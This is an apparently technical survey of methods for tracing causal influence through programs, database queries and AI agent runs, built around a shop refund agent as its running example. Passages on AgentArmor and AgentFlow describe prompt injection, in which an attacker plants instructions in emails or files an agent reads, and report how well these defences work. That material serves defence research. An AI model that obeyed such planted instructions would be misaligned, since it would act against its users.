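A tracker can mark too many values even when a program has no branches. *Fine Grained Dataflow Tracking with Proximal Gradients* (Ryan, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a program that doubles a number and then reads its last binary digit. That digit is always 0, but a simple tracker still marks it as depending on the input. The paper's other example adds 8a to b/8. A change in a moves the total 64 times as much as an equal change in b, but the marks don't show this difference because a mark is either present or absent.

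### Proximal gradients

Ryan and colleagues wanted to replace the marks with slopes, which have a size and a direction. Programs are full of operations that have no ordinary slope, such as rounding, remainders and operations on single binary digits. *Proximal gradient analysis* estimates a slope for them by testing nearby inputs. It builds on the proximal operator, a standard tool in optimisation, which looks for a low value of f without straying far from x:

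prox(x) = the y that minimises f(y) + ½ × |x − y|²

Data can matter whether it raises or lowers a result, so Ryan and colleagues changed the first term to reward any change in f. For an input x and a step v, they use:

- y* = whichever of x + v, x + 2v, x + 3v, … minimises −|f(x) − f(y)| + ½ × |x − y|²
- slope = (f(y*) − f(x)) ÷ |y* − x| × |v|

Suppose the shop pays refunds in whole units, so the refund is a tenth of the price, rounded down. At a price of 200, raising the price by 1 to 5 units leaves the refund at 20. Lowering it by 1 unit reduces the refund to 19 and scores −1 + ½ = −½, while lowering it by 2 units scores −1 + 2 = 1. The method therefore chooses the drop of 1 and gets a slope of 1 unit of refund per unit of price. An ordinary derivative would not help here, but this slope is ten times the average of 0.1 because a price of 200 is at the edge of a step.

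The method combines the slopes using a version of the chain rule, in which the slope from one operation sets the step size for the next. In the doubling example, it therefore moves in steps of 2 after the doubling, finds that the last digit is always 0, and correctly gives a slope of zero.

The method still misses influence that works by changing which branch runs. If a test input would send the program down another branch, the method sets the slope to zero because it analyzes only the branch that ran. It can detect that lateness feeds into the comparison on line 4, but it still gives lateness no influence on the refund. Ryan and colleagues left sampling across branches to future work.

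They compared their prototype with three taint trackers on seven programs that read files, totaling about 392,000 lines of code. They asked whether each byte of a small input file affected the values tested at the program's branches. To estimate the right answers, they changed each byte in ten ways and watched for changes in those values. They counted only executions that followed the original path, because none of the systems can detect implicit flows. The table gives averages calculated from their per-program results. Precision is the share of reported influences that were real, recall is the share of real influences that were reported, and F1 combines the two.

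| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proximal gradients | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| DataFlowSanitizer | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| libdft (five programs) | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| Neutaint | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.06 |

Proximal gradients had the best F1 on all seven programs. The published F1 figures for libdft seem to be too low, since on four of its five programs they are about half of what its precision and recall imply. Correcting them would raise libdft's average to about 0.40 but wouldn't change which method scored best. Neutaint, which trains a neural network on many executions to estimate influence, did better than proximal gradients at a different task, finding the most influential bytes with 64 percent accuracy against 44 percent.

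DataFlowSanitizer had higher recall than proximal gradients on every program, so an investigator who must not miss an influence may prefer it despite its false alarms.

Tracking slopes instead of marks added little overhead. The prototype took 3.2 percent more time and 1.5 percent more memory than DataFlowSanitizer on average, and about 22 percent more of each in the worst case. Both tools add a lot of overhead compared with running the program normally. The prototype more than tripled the running time of one program and used between two and five times the usual memory. It also follows only one source at a time, so explaining the effect of 500 input bytes takes 500 executions.

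Ryan and colleagues also tested both methods on 21 publicly catalogued security flaws. Proximal gradients found the dangerous flow of data in 19 of them, and taint tracking found it in 17. In the two that only proximal gradients found, the taint trackers marked so much data that they ran out of labels and crashed. Both methods missed the remaining two because the influence passed through branches.

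### Symbolic execution

To handle branches properly, an analyst can run the function on symbols instead of numbers. *Symbolic execution* starts with the price as an unknown P and the delay as an unknown D. At line 4 the answer depends on D, so the analysis splits and follows both branches, noting the condition for each. Together, the conditions along one route form its *path condition*, and the refund function has two:

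| Path condition | Refund |
|---|---|
| D ≥ 5 | 0.1 × P |
| D < 5 | 0 |

The actual order had D = 6, so it took the first path. To find out what would have changed the result, the analyst negates the condition to get D < 5 and gives it to a *solver*, a program that finds values meeting a set of logical conditions or proves that none exist. A plain solver may return any valid answer, such as 0 days, so the analyst also asks for the value closest to 6. If delays are in whole days, the answer is 4, which means the customer would have received nothing if the parcel had arrived two days sooner.

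"Closest" must be defined carefully when several inputs can change. Cutting the price by 1 also changes the refund to 19.90. The analyst has to say which change in the result matters and how to weigh a day of delay against a unit of price.

Real path conditions are longer. *NEUROTESTGEN* (Zhang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses a solver to find inputs that reach untested lines of code. One of its examples takes a number n and returns early if n is negative or equal to 2. Otherwise it sets the last binary digit of n to 1, which makes n odd, and tests whether the result is divisible by 3. To reach the code that runs only if that test passes, n must satisfy all of these conditions. The number 3 does, but 2 does not, because the program returns before 2 can be changed to 3 and pass the final test.

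The answer for the refund function is an exact counterfactual because the function has no noise term. Rerunning the function with a delay of 4 days would give the result for that case, but the path condition covers every delay below 5 days and proves that no refund was possible for any of them.

The answer is exact only if two assumptions hold. The function must not read anything the analysis has left out, such as a clock or a file. The solver's arithmetic must also match that of the computer, which stores 0.1 only approximately. Counting money in whole cents avoids most mismatches. Even then, the answer is exact only for this one node. It gives the refund the function would have returned for a delay of 4 days, but not what the model would have done after reading it.

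### Mixing real and symbolic values

The *concolic* variant, whose name combines "concrete" and "symbolic", runs the program on real inputs and collects the path condition as it goes. It suits an agent run well because the log already contains real inputs. The analyst runs the function with P = 200 and D = 6, records the condition D ≥ 5, negates it to D < 5, finds a solution, D = 4, and runs the function again to confirm that the refund is 0.

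The real values also help when the solver can't analyze part of the program, such as a compiled library. Suppose the library takes the customer's country and returns the function's threshold in days, and the real run shows that it returned 5. The analyst can put 5 into the path condition and still find that a delay of 4 days would have changed the result. But the analyst can't determine how the country affected the result, because the analysis treats the 5 as a constant with no link to the country.

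### Where exact analysis stops

Each independent yes-or-no branch doubles the number of paths, so 20 of them give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 paths. This growth is called *path explosion*. Loops can make it worse, since one, two and three passes through a loop all count as different paths. Li and colleagues note that KLEE, a widely used symbolic execution tool, counts paths this way and so would never finish with an unbounded loop unless the user sets a limit. With a limit, it may miss something that happens only on a later pass.

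An analyst who wants to explain a single run can avoid much of this work. A run through 20 branches follows one path with 20 conditions. For each branch, the analyst can keep the earlier conditions, negate the condition at that branch, and solve, which takes 20 solver queries instead of a million. Each solution is an input that leaves the original path at the chosen branch. But the program may still reach the same result by another path, and proving that no input closer to the original would change the result can still require searching many paths.

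Other obstacles come from code that the solver can't analyze. Analysts can sometimes study a compiled library as machine code, but this is harder, and the meaning of the variables is lost. The result of a network call depends on another computer. According to Li and colleagues, the usual solution is to use a real recorded value or to write a *stub*, a stand-in that states what the call may return. Writing stubs takes a lot of work, and a conclusion that relies on a stub may be wrong if the stub's author misunderstood the real service.

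Although a model call is also arithmetic in principle, no solver can handle billions of weights and thousands of words of context, and a solver can't even be tried when the provider keeps the weights secret. Code analysis therefore has to treat a model call as another outside service, and dependence graphs that span a whole agent need some other method to link the call's inputs to its outputs.

Even code that stays on one machine often goes beyond simple arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues sorted the paths through 2,971 methods (small units of code) in 14 Java projects. Only 19 percent of the 7,406 paths operated purely on numbers, and the rest involved objects, text or calls to other code. They used the solver only for the numerical paths, and it skipped the bodies of loops. Some solvers can reason about simple text, so the other 81 percent of paths may not all be beyond solvers. The refund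 function would fall outside the numerical group because it includes a greeting, although slicing would remove that line.

### Language models as solvers

Li and colleagues kept the division into paths but replaced the solver with a language model. Their tool, AutoExe, groups paths that visit the same lines, regardless of how many times they repeat a loop. A program has a finite number of lines, so there are finitely many groups and the analysis always ends. For each group, AutoExe removes the branches that none of its paths take, slices away the lines that don't affect the property being checked, and turns the rest back into ordinary source code. It then prompts the model to check whether the property always holds.

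AutoExe's advantage is that it can be applied more widely. It accepts properties written in plain English and code in C, Java or Python. It can also attempt loops, linked data structures and calls to outside code without a formal description of them, because a language model can guess what a library function does from its name and from similar code in its training data.

Li and colleagues tested seven models on two sets of programs, most or all of them solutions to coding puzzles. On 85 Python programs, average accuracy was 91.1 percent with AutoExe and 86.4 percent when the model read the whole program at once. On 31 programs with more demanding properties, the averages were 72.4 and 65.9 percent. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, gained the most, rising from 83.5 to 98.8 percent on the Python set. Gemma 3 27B did worse with AutoExe on both sets. Published puzzle solutions presumably do what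 their descriptions ask in most cases, so a model that always answered "holds" might also score well on the Python set.

They also tested two small models on five known crashes in programs for X11, a system for displaying windows on a screen. The models found none of them when given whole files, one when given the relevant functions, and three when given slices, which averaged about half a percent of the files' length. All five cases contained a bug, and the researchers supplied the condition to check, so the test doesn't measure how often the models would raise false alarms.

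In exchange, the user gives up proof, because a language model only predicts whether a property holds. When a conventional solver concludes that no input can violate a property, that conclusion follows logically, provided that the code was translated correctly. Li and colleagues show how a model's prediction can fail, using a function that rounds numbers to the nearest integer and rounds halves away from zero. The property to check was that rounding never increases a number's absolute value, which is false because 1.5 becomes 2. GPT-4o mini wrongly predicted that the property always held when given the whole function, but found the violation when given a slice containing only the branch for numbers that end in .5. CrossHair, a conventional symbolic execution tool for Python, also missed the violation, so a conventional tool that finds no counterexample hasn't necessarily proved that none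 exists.

AutoExe is approximate in other ways. Its parser may misread code, and it matches some definitions by name alone. The number of groups is finite but can still be too large to work through.

The loss matters more for some answers than for others. Running the function with a delay of 4 days is enough to check a model's answer that this delay would have removed the refund, but no single run can confirm an answer that no price could have changed the outcome. Zhang and colleagues make use of this difference. They have a language model propose inputs for the paths they don't give to the solver, and a second model trace the code. They then run the resulting tests and measure which lines the tests reach. Compared with an earlier tool that left most of the reasoning to the language model, their system raised the share of lines tested from 70.9 to 75.9 percent with Claude 3.5 Haiku. With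 the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share rose only from 91.7 to 92.9 percent.

### Where a database answer came from

A database query is also a program, but its restricted language makes it possible to record exactly how each answer arose. Suppose the shop keeps orders in one table and delivery records in another, and both the courier and the local depot record deliveries.

| Label | Table | Contents |
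|---|---|---|
| o | Orders | order 4417, price 200 |
| c | Deliveries | order 4417, 6 days late, recorded by courier |
| d | Deliveries | order 4417, 6 days late, recorded by depot |

The agent queries the database for the order number and price of every order with a delivery record at least 5 days late. The database *joins* the tables, pairing each order with the delivery records that have the same order number. There are two such pairs, and both give the same answer, order 4417 at a price of 200.

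Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, represent the origin of such an answer as a polynomial. The query multiplies the labels of rows that it uses together and adds the labels of alternatives. Here the polynomial is:

o × c + o × d

In words, there are two ways to get this answer, each using the order row and one of the delivery records. To see what would happen without a row, the investigator replaces its label with 0 and the others with 1. Without the courier's record, the total is 1 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1, so the answer remains. Without the order row, or without both delivery records, the total is 0 and the answer is lost. If a clerk corrected only the courier's record to 4 days, that record would fail the 5-day test, but the agent would still see a late order because the depot's record would remain.

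A plain list of contributing rows would lose this information. Green and colleagues give an example in which two answers both depend on the rows r and s. The first has the polynomial 2r² + rs, so it can be derived from r alone, in two ways that each use r twice. The second has 2s² + rs and can be derived from s alone. Someone who distrusts row s should still accept the first answer and doubt the second, but a list would show the same two rows for both.

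The same polynomial can be used to answer other questions, such as how many times an answer appears, by substituting different values for the labels. If the database holds 5 copies of row r and 1 of row s, the first answer appears 2 × 25 + 5 × 1 = 55 times. Green and colleagues prove that this works for any type of label whose addition and multiplication follow a short list of familiar algebraic laws. Such a structure is called a commutative semiring, hence the title of their paper.

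The method covers queries that select, combine and merge rows. It has no subtraction, so it doesn't cover a query for late orders that haven't been refunded, where adding a row to the refunds table can remove an order from the results. The polynomial also contains only rows that exist, so it can't show what a missing delivery record would have changed.

### Shapley values of rows

The polynomial gives the structure of the answer but doesn't give each row a single score. *The Shapley Value of Tuples in Query Answering* (Livshits, Bertossi and colleagues, 2019) computes one by treating rows, or tuples, as the players in a Shapley calculation. The result counts as 1 if the query finds an answer and 0 if it doesn't. *From Database Repairs to Causality in Databases and Beyond* (2023) points out that, for queries that never lose an answer when a row is added, each added row changes this result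 by either 0 or 1. Each row's value for such a query therefore lies between 0 and 1.

The three rows in the example can be added in six sequences. The order row completes the answer whenever at least one delivery record is already there, which happens in four of the six sequences, so its value is 2/3. The courier's record completes the answer only if it comes after the order row and before the depot's record. This happens in one of the six sequences, so its value is 1/6, and the depot's record also gets 1/6.

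Livshits and colleagues compare the Shapley value with two earlier measures. *Causal effect* is how much the chosen row raises the chance of an answer when each of the other rows is removed with probability one half. *Responsibility* is based on how many other rows one would have to remove before the chosen row became essential.

| Row | Effect of removing it alone | Shapley value | Causal effect | Responsibility |
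|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | answer lost | 2/3 | 3/4 | 1 |
| Courier's record | none | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Depot's record | none | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

All three measures give some credit to each delivery record, although removing either record alone has no effect. Only the Shapley values add up to 1. Livshits and colleagues favour them for their theoretical basis and wide use, but accept that nobody has yet shown which measure is right for database rows.

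The investigator also has to decide which rows are in question. Livshits and colleagues let the user treat some rows as given. If nobody doubts that the order exists, the two delivery records each get half the credit. This choice can change the shares a lot. In their example, a query checks whether any listed researcher has a publication. Four researchers do, and each gets 1/4 of the credit if only the researcher rows are in question. If the publication rows are in question too, each of the two researchers with two papers gets about 0.18, and each of the two with one paper gets about 0.10.

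Exact values are practical to compute for only some queries. For a join of two different tables, the time needed grows only as a polynomial in the number of rows, but adding a third table can change this. Suppose the shop asks whether any open order contains a recalled product, using separate tables for open orders, the products in each order, and recalls. Livshits and colleagues prove that computing exact values for a query of this shape is intractable in general. They also prove that random sampling can approximate the values efficiently, with a guaranteed limit on the relative error, so an investigator who can accept an estimate can still analyze a larger join.

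### Databases and search engines

All of these database methods assume that the investigator knows the rows and the query. Computing a Shapley value requires being able to work out the query's answer for any subset of the rows. The investigator can do this easily, without disturbing anyone, by deleting rows from a saved copy of the shop's tables.

If the shop rents its document search from a vendor, the investigator can't remove last year's refund policy from the index and run yesterday's ranking again. The investigator can change the wording of the search and see what comes back, but this tests the effect of the query, not of the documents. If the results also change between two identical searches, the investigator can't easily separate the effect of new wording from the effect of time.

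A search engine also differs from a simple join because it returns only a short list, perhaps the top ten, so adding a document can push another off the end. The rule that adding a row changes the result by 0 or 1 then fails. If the shop's search returned only the top document and last year's policy ranked first, adding that old policy to the index would have removed the current one from the results, a change of −1. Shapley values can be negative, so one could still calculate them, but the polynomials of Green and colleagues have no term for a document that keeps another out of the results.

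The difference is mostly in how much access an investigator has to the search system. If the shop ran open-source search software on its own computers and saved a copy of the index each night, an investigator could delete the old policy from the copy, repeat the search and see which document came first. With the vendor's service, an investigator can use the log to establish which documents the model received, but not which change to the index would have put the current policy first.

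## Dependence graphs that pass through model calls

To trace the refund of 20 back through the whole run, an investigator has to follow it through several model calls as well as the function and the database. Program analysts already have a graph for following influence through code, and researchers have begun to extend it to agents. It contains two kinds of link:

- *Control dependence* links a step to whatever decides whether it runs. In the refund function, line 5 calculates the amount only if the test on line 4 succeeds.
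- *Data dependence* links a step to whatever produced a value it uses. Line 7 returns the amount that line 5 calculated.

The *program dependence graph*, which Ferrante, Ottenstein and Warren described in 1987, combines the two, and slicing follows its links backwards.

Both kinds of link also occur in an agent run. The payment has a control dependence on the model's decision to pay, and the amount paid has a data dependence on the function's result. Tracing the model's decision back to its causes is harder. Line 5 names the price it uses, but the log of a model call doesn't show which parts of the context affected the decision.

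### Linking each step to everything before it

The conservative rule treats each model output as depending on everything in the model's context. An agent's context usually holds the whole run so far, so the first step depends on the user's request, the second on the request and the first step, and so on. Ten steps therefore have 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 links, and a hundred steps have 5,050.

This rule misses no influence that passes through the context, but it excludes very little. Code analysis can prove that the customer's name does not affect the refund function's result. But if the complaint is signed, the model also read the name before deciding to pay, so the rule makes the name a possible cause of the payment again. A cautious method should include it, since a language model could treat customers differently because of their names. In a long run, however, the slice for the last action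 will contain nearly everything that happened.

Zhao (2026), in *GRADE*, calls this assumption "full history" and shows that it gives any two runs of the same length the same graph, whatever the agents did in them. Not counting the user's request, n steps always have n(n − 1)/2 links between them, and the longest chain always has n − 1 links.

### Asking a model which inputs mattered

The alternative is to have another language model choose the links, as in *AGENTARMOR* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). AgentArmor builds its graph while the agent is running, from a log of the instructions, the user's request, the agent's written reasoning, and each tool call and observation. It puts these in order and splits every tool call into the tool's name and its parameters. For each new call, it gives a language model the earlier prompts and observations, along with the agent's reasoning, and asks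 which of them contributed to the call. The model returns a list of sources and a rationale.

Splitting the call lets AgentArmor separate control dependence from data dependence. If a user asks the agent to remind people about a meeting, the request gets a control link to the email tool because it led the agent to choose that tool. The observation containing people's addresses gets a data link to the "recipient" parameter. For the refund, a good analyser would link the policy and the delay to the choice of the payment tool, and would link the function's result to the amount.

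Some effects of a tool never appear in the log. For instance, downloading a code repository creates a folder that the agent may read much later. AgentArmor therefore also has a registry of what each tool reads and changes, and uses it to add the missing files and their links to the graph.

Wang and colleagues built AgentArmor to stop *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email, web page or file that the agent will read. AgentArmor gives each source a level of trust and passes it along the links, much as taint tracking passes marks through code. A step with several sources gets the lowest level among them. If the decision to call a payment tool traces back to a stranger's email, AgentArmor can stop the run before the payment goes through.

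The researchers tested AgentArmor on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in areas such as email, banking and travel, with planted instructions. It reduced the share of successful attacks from 41 to 3 percent, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 73 to 72 percent. In a breakdown by type of attack, it caught 93 percent of the attacks that would have succeeded against GPT-4o and wrongly stopped about 2 percent of harmless runs. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, these figures were 85 and 8 percent. The paper is inconsistent about some details, such as the number of test cases, which is over 7,000 in one place and 629 in another.

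Wang and colleagues also ran CaMeL, an earlier defence that writes a program for each request and controls the flow of data through that program. CaMeL let no attacks through but completed only 48 percent of ordinary tasks. Wang and colleagues accept that CaMeL's protection is better in theory, because AgentArmor's graph depends on a language model's judgement.

For causal tracing, the main gap is that these results measure whether attacks were blocked, not whether the inferred links are correct. An analyser could omit many harmless links and still score well, and none of the paper's five research questions is about the accuracy of individual links. The analyser relies partly on the agent's written reasoning, which may leave out what influenced the choice, and some providers hide that reasoning entirely. It also reads the attacker's text and could be misled by it. Building the graph is also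 slow, taking 70 percent of AgentArmor's running time of about 21 seconds.

In most of the remaining failures, the user had told the agent to follow the instructions in a file, and an attacker had added instructions to that file. Correctly linking the action to the file doesn't reveal the attack, because the user's request made the file a legitimate source of instructions. AgentArmor can be set to forbid actions that come from a file in this way, which catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate work.

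### Graphs drawn before the agent runs

AgentArmor needs a run to analyse, but *AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool, AgentFlow, that builds its graph from the agent's source code before anyone runs it. AgentFlow handles Python programs written with five common frameworks (libraries for building agents). In these frameworks, a developer typically creates an agent by listing its model, instructions and tools, along with any other agents it can pass work to. Ordinary program analysis treats this as a function call with a few arguments, and so misses that the model may later call any tool on the list.

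AgentFlow has rules for 143 such constructs. It finds them in the code, traces each name back to its definition, and adds links first within each agent and then between agents. In one example, a research agent can search the web and hand work to an operations agent, which can send email after a person approves. The graph has a route from the research agent to the email tool that passes through the operations agent and the approval step. The two agents also share a memory store, so the graph shows that what the research agent saves there could affect what the operations agent does.

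The source code can't show which tools the model will choose, so AgentFlow includes every route the program allows. This is essentially the conservative rule applied to components instead of steps. The graph stays much smaller because a tool appears once no matter how often the agent calls it. In a sample of 60 projects, the median graph had 17 nodes and 28 links.

Wang and colleagues then ran AgentFlow on 5,399 GitHub projects to find cases where text from a prompt could influence what an agent passes to a sensitive tool, such as one that sends messages or runs commands. AgentFlow reported such risks in 238 projects, or 4.4 percent. Two of the researchers checked 100 reports by hand and judged 73 to be real. In 25 of the other 27, the prompt could influence the tool's input, but the tool was less dangerous than AgentFlow had rated it, for example because it could only read a file. The dependence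 analysis was therefore right in about 98 of the 100 reports.

The researchers also checked 100 agents that had powerful tools but no reported risk, and found that AgentFlow had missed risks in 9 of them, usually because developers had written their own wrappers around tools or attached tools while the program was running. A method that tries to include every possible route can still miss those created by code it doesn't recognise.

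A graph of this kind shows only what the agent could have done. To someone investigating a particular refund, it might show that documents from the shop's search could affect a payment, but not whether the agent used the search on the day in question.

### Predicting and locating failures

Dependence graphs should help predict which runs fail if they capture how a run works. Zhao tested this with GRADE, a graph that uses one set of links for the order of steps and another for their dependences. Each dependence link is labelled by the evidence for it. A link is *observed* if the log shows the relevant access to a file, database row or other resource, *declared* if developers added logging to record what each step reads and writes, and *inferred* if it rests on an assumption such as full history.

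The prediction tests used 3,114 recorded runs from six collections, all with observed links. For files and web pages, Zhao linked each access to the most recent earlier access to the same item. For tau-bench, a collection of database tasks, Zhao linked each important change to every earlier read, because the logs don't show which read the model relied on.

The length of a run already says something about whether it will fail. Zhao therefore began with a simple statistical model that used four counts (steps, tool calls, decisions and agents), and then added four measurements of the dependence graph:

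- the number of links per step
- the length of the longest chain
- the largest share of the run that relies directly on one step
- the largest share of the run that one step relies on

Each score below is the chance that the model rates a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one, so guessing would score 0.5. The three right-hand columns use the graph measurements as well as the four counts. For the rewired version, Zhao kept the number of earlier steps each step depended on but changed which steps those were.

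| Collection | Counts only | Observed links | Rewired links | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tau-bench (databases) | 0.619 | 0.665 | 0.654 | 0.618 |
| SWE-agent (programming) | 0.628 | 0.713 | 0.710 | 0.595 |
| SWE-Gym (programming) | 0.663 | 0.804 | 0.811 | 0.828 |
| OpenHands (programming) | 0.698 | 0.695 | 0.693 | 0.698 |
| tau2-bench (databases) | 0.722 | 0.706 | 0.713 | 0.716 |
| AgentRewardBench (web) | 0.765 | 0.756 | 0.761 | 0.754 |

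Observed links improved prediction in the first three collections, but rewired links did almost as well. Zhao had predicted that observed links would do better, but the average difference across the six collections was −0.0003. The benefit may therefore come from how many earlier steps each step is linked to, rather than which ones. However, the test could have missed a real difference because rewiring can't change two of the four measurements.

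The gain was largest on SWE-Gym, but that is also where there is most reason to doubt it. The full-history graph scored higher there than the observed links, even though it contains only the length of the run. It probably helped because its measurements let the simple model fit a curved relationship between length and failure that it couldn't otherwise capture. Zhao also could not rule out a zero gain on tau-bench after allowing for the choice of tasks. On SWE-agent, the gain disappeared when the model had to predict failures on tasks it hadn't seen in training.

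Zhao also tried to locate the faulty step in 126 failed runs from Who&When, a collection of multi-agent runs with the mistakes labelled. A model using the order of steps and the handoffs between agents placed the faulty step among its top three guesses in 61 percent of runs. Ranking steps by position alone did so in 52 percent, and random guessing in 35 percent. The dependence links contributed nothing to this result. Who&When doesn't record what each step read or wrote, so Zhao could use only the full-history rule, under which the number of steps that a step depends on is just its position in the run.

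### Possible influence and ruling causes out

None of these graphs proves that one step influenced another. Zhao states that an observed link records shared access to a resource, "not proven reliance". Cui (2026), in *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, gives the links tentative names such as "may_data_depend_on". AgentArmor's links are a stronger claim because a model has judged that the source contributed, but that judgement can be wrong.

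The links also don't record how strongly one item affects another. In the earlier example, changing "6 days late" to "4 days late" cut the chance of payment by 85 percentage points. The graph would have the same link from the delay to the decision even if that change had no effect. Telling these cases apart requires changing the text and rerunning the model call.

One reply is that an investigator needs to know only which influences were possible to rule causes out. If no route leads from a document to the payment, the document can't have caused it, and no measurement is needed. This rules out any document the agent retrieved only after paying, and any web page read by a separate agent that passed nothing on. Cui gives an example in code, where an agent can supply a command to a tool, but the tool replaces it with a fixed command before running anything. The command that runs doesn't depend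 on the agent's input, even though the tool looks dangerous to anyone who knows only that it runs commands.

The reply is sound, but it requires a graph with no missing routes. An absent link in AgentArmor's graph means only that a language model didn't mark the item as relevant. The 9 risks that AgentFlow missed show that source code analysis also has gaps. Cui's own tool found evidence of a dependence on some input for 41 percent of 23,866 sensitive operations in 67 projects. The other 59 percent may still depend on an input, because the tool mostly follows values through nearby code and is less thorough for JavaScript and TypeScript than for Python.

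The conservative rule is safer for this purpose, but it covers only the context. Suppose one of the shop's agents corrects the delivery date in the order table and another agent reads the table an hour later. The two share no context, so an investigator who relied only on a graph of their contexts would wrongly rule out the first agent as a cause. The graph also needs links through files, databases and anything else both agents can reach.

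Even with those links, the rule can't exclude much when a single model call reads the whole run. Developers can change that by giving each call less to read. If the shop's code passed only the price, the delay and the policy to the model that decides on payment, the conservative rule would link the decision to just those three inputs. It would then rule out the customer's name, provided that the name hadn't affected any of them earlier. But the model would also miss a good reason for a refund that appeared only in the complaint.

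## Causal effects of a tool step on the rest of the run

To measure how strongly the delivery record influenced the refund, an investigator must change the record's contents, let the agent continue from there, and compare the outcomes. This is harder than replacing one line in a set of equations, because a tool call can change more than one thing and the steps after it may differ by chance alone.

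### The two results of a tool call

When the shop's agent pays the refund, the payment tool takes 20 out of the shop's account and returns a line of text stating the amount paid. The model reads the text, and later tool calls can read the account. If an investigator edits only one of these results, the run may enter a situation that could never have occurred.

An investigator working in a copy of the shop's systems might want to know what the agent would have done if the payment had failed. Changing the text to "payment declined" doesn't reverse the payment, so the 20 is still missing from the account. If the model tries again, the customer gets 40. If it looks up the order first, it finds a refund that contradicts the message. Neither rerun shows how the agent handles a payment that really was declined.

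In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) distinguish the history that the model sees from the environment state and from the process state, which includes open files and the position of any random-number generator. Editing only the history measures a *controlled direct effect*, which is the effect of changing what the agent reads while the world stays the same. If an error also changed the world, this edit pairs a corrected history with a damaged world. They call that pair "off-support" because the system would not produce it by itself. Measuring the total effect of such an error requires restarting from a point before it, or changing the history and the world together.

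Tools that only read data are easier to handle. An investigator can change "6 days late" to "4 days late" in the text, and the mismatch with the order table matters only if something reads the table again. The investigator can avoid the mismatch by editing the row in a copy of the database and then running the query.

Investigators can also separate the two results on purpose. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, did something similar with chat assistants that keep a long-term memory. A wrong answer can affect the later conversation through the stored memory or through the user's next question. They ran each conversation four times, sending the error by both routes, by one of them, or by neither, and calculated:

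Interaction = effect of both routes − effect of memory alone − effect of the question alone

A simulated user held 15-turn conversations with two small models, and an error entered at turn 3. The error raised the share of replies containing it by 58 and 64 percentage points on the next turn, but by only 4 and 7 points twelve turns after it entered. The interaction between the two routes, dialogue and memory, was mostly negative or near zero, perhaps because one route was often enough to cause the error. The researchers also repaired one model's conversations three turns after the error. Correcting the dialogue removed 27.5 percent of the remaining effect, restoring the memory removed 70.2 percent, and doing both removed 98.3 percent. This comparison probably favours memory somewhat, because the researchers kept only conversations in which the error had entered the memory. The same four-run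 design would work for a payment tool, with the returned text and the account balance as the two routes.

*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) gives a general formula for splitting the total effect of an action into a part that passes through later agents' actions and a part that passes through changes in the environment. The formula calculates the second part in reverse, as what would be lost or gained if the change did not spread through the environment.

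### Five interventions

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes an open-source tool that offers five ways to intervene on one step of a run and then lets the agent continue. The user supplies a scoring function that rates the finished run from 0 to 1.

| Intervention | What changes | Example in the refund run |
|---|---|---|
| Resample | the model chooses again from the same context | the model decides afresh whether to pay |
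| Force an action | the investigator picks the action | the decision becomes "refuse" |
| Replace an observation | the text that a tool returned | the delivery record says 4 days late |
| Edit the context | the history that the model sees | the refund policy is missing |
| Change the policy | the model that makes the decisions | a newer model takes over |

("Policy" in the last row is a term from reinforcement learning for whatever chooses the actions, and has nothing to do with the shop's refund policy.)

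After any of these changes, the agent makes all later decisions again. Because the model's choices involve chance, Shah does each rerun many times and reports how often the outcome is bad, with a confidence interval. Resampling a step changes only the model's random choice there, so it shows how much the outcome depended on that choice.

None of the five interventions directly changes the environment state. Shah's demonstrations use mock tools with reproducible results, and the paper leaves out real tools with side effects. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, adopts the same five interventions and proposes a safeguard for real tools. Developers would declare whether each tool is harmless to run, safe to repeat, reversible or unsafe. Replay software would refuse to run the unsafe tools and record each refusal, because dropping those cases without a record could distort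 the estimated effect.

The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) defines the effect of an event as the run's score minus its score in a rerun without that event. Mahale avoids deleting steps because doing so can put the agent in a situation it would not normally meet. In the refund run, for example, a model that gets no reply to its database query may send the query again.

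### Two total effects and a direct effect

Mahale defines three measures of a step's effect. In these measures, y is the outcome of the actual run, Y is the outcome of a rerun, aₖ is the action at step k, and aₖ′ is its replacement. U stands for the chance inputs to later steps, and E stands for an average over reruns.

- Total effect with fresh noise = E[Y, with aₖ set to aₖ′ and new U after step k] − y
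- Total effect with common random numbers = E[Y, with aₖ set to aₖ′ and U after step k as in the actual run] − y
- Direct effect = E[Y, with aₖ set to aₖ′ and every later action as in the actual run] − y

Both total effects allow later steps to respond to the change, whereas the direct effect is measured with those steps kept as they were before. The *mediated effect* is the part that works by changing later steps, and it equals the total effect measured with common random numbers minus the direct effect.

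In the earlier sampler example, the model paid with probability 0.95 after reading "6 days late" and 0.10 after reading "4 days late". If it paid in the actual run (y = 1), changing 6 to 4 has an effect of 0.10 − 1 = −0.90 with fresh noise. With common random numbers, the effect is either −1 or 0, depending on the draw in the actual run.

Fresh noise also produces a measured effect even when nothing has changed. If the investigator leaves the value at 6 days and reruns the decision, the model pays in 95 of 100 reruns on average, so the measured effect is −0.05.

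### A chain with two irrelevant steps

Mahale built a four-step chain to show how far this can mislead. Each step is 0 or 1:

- a₀ is a fair coin flip that nothing uses.
- a₁ is a fair coin flip that stands for a retrieval.
- a₂ is another fair coin flip that nothing uses.
- a₃ is a tool call that acts on the retrieval. It equals a₁ with probability 0.9 and is the opposite of a₁ otherwise.
- The outcome is y = 0.5 × a₁ + 0.5 × a₃.

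In the run that Mahale analyses, the steps are 0, 1, 1 and 1, so y = 1. The intervention is to resample one step.

| Step | Total effect, fresh noise | Total effect, common random numbers | Direct effect | Mediated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₀, irrelevant | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
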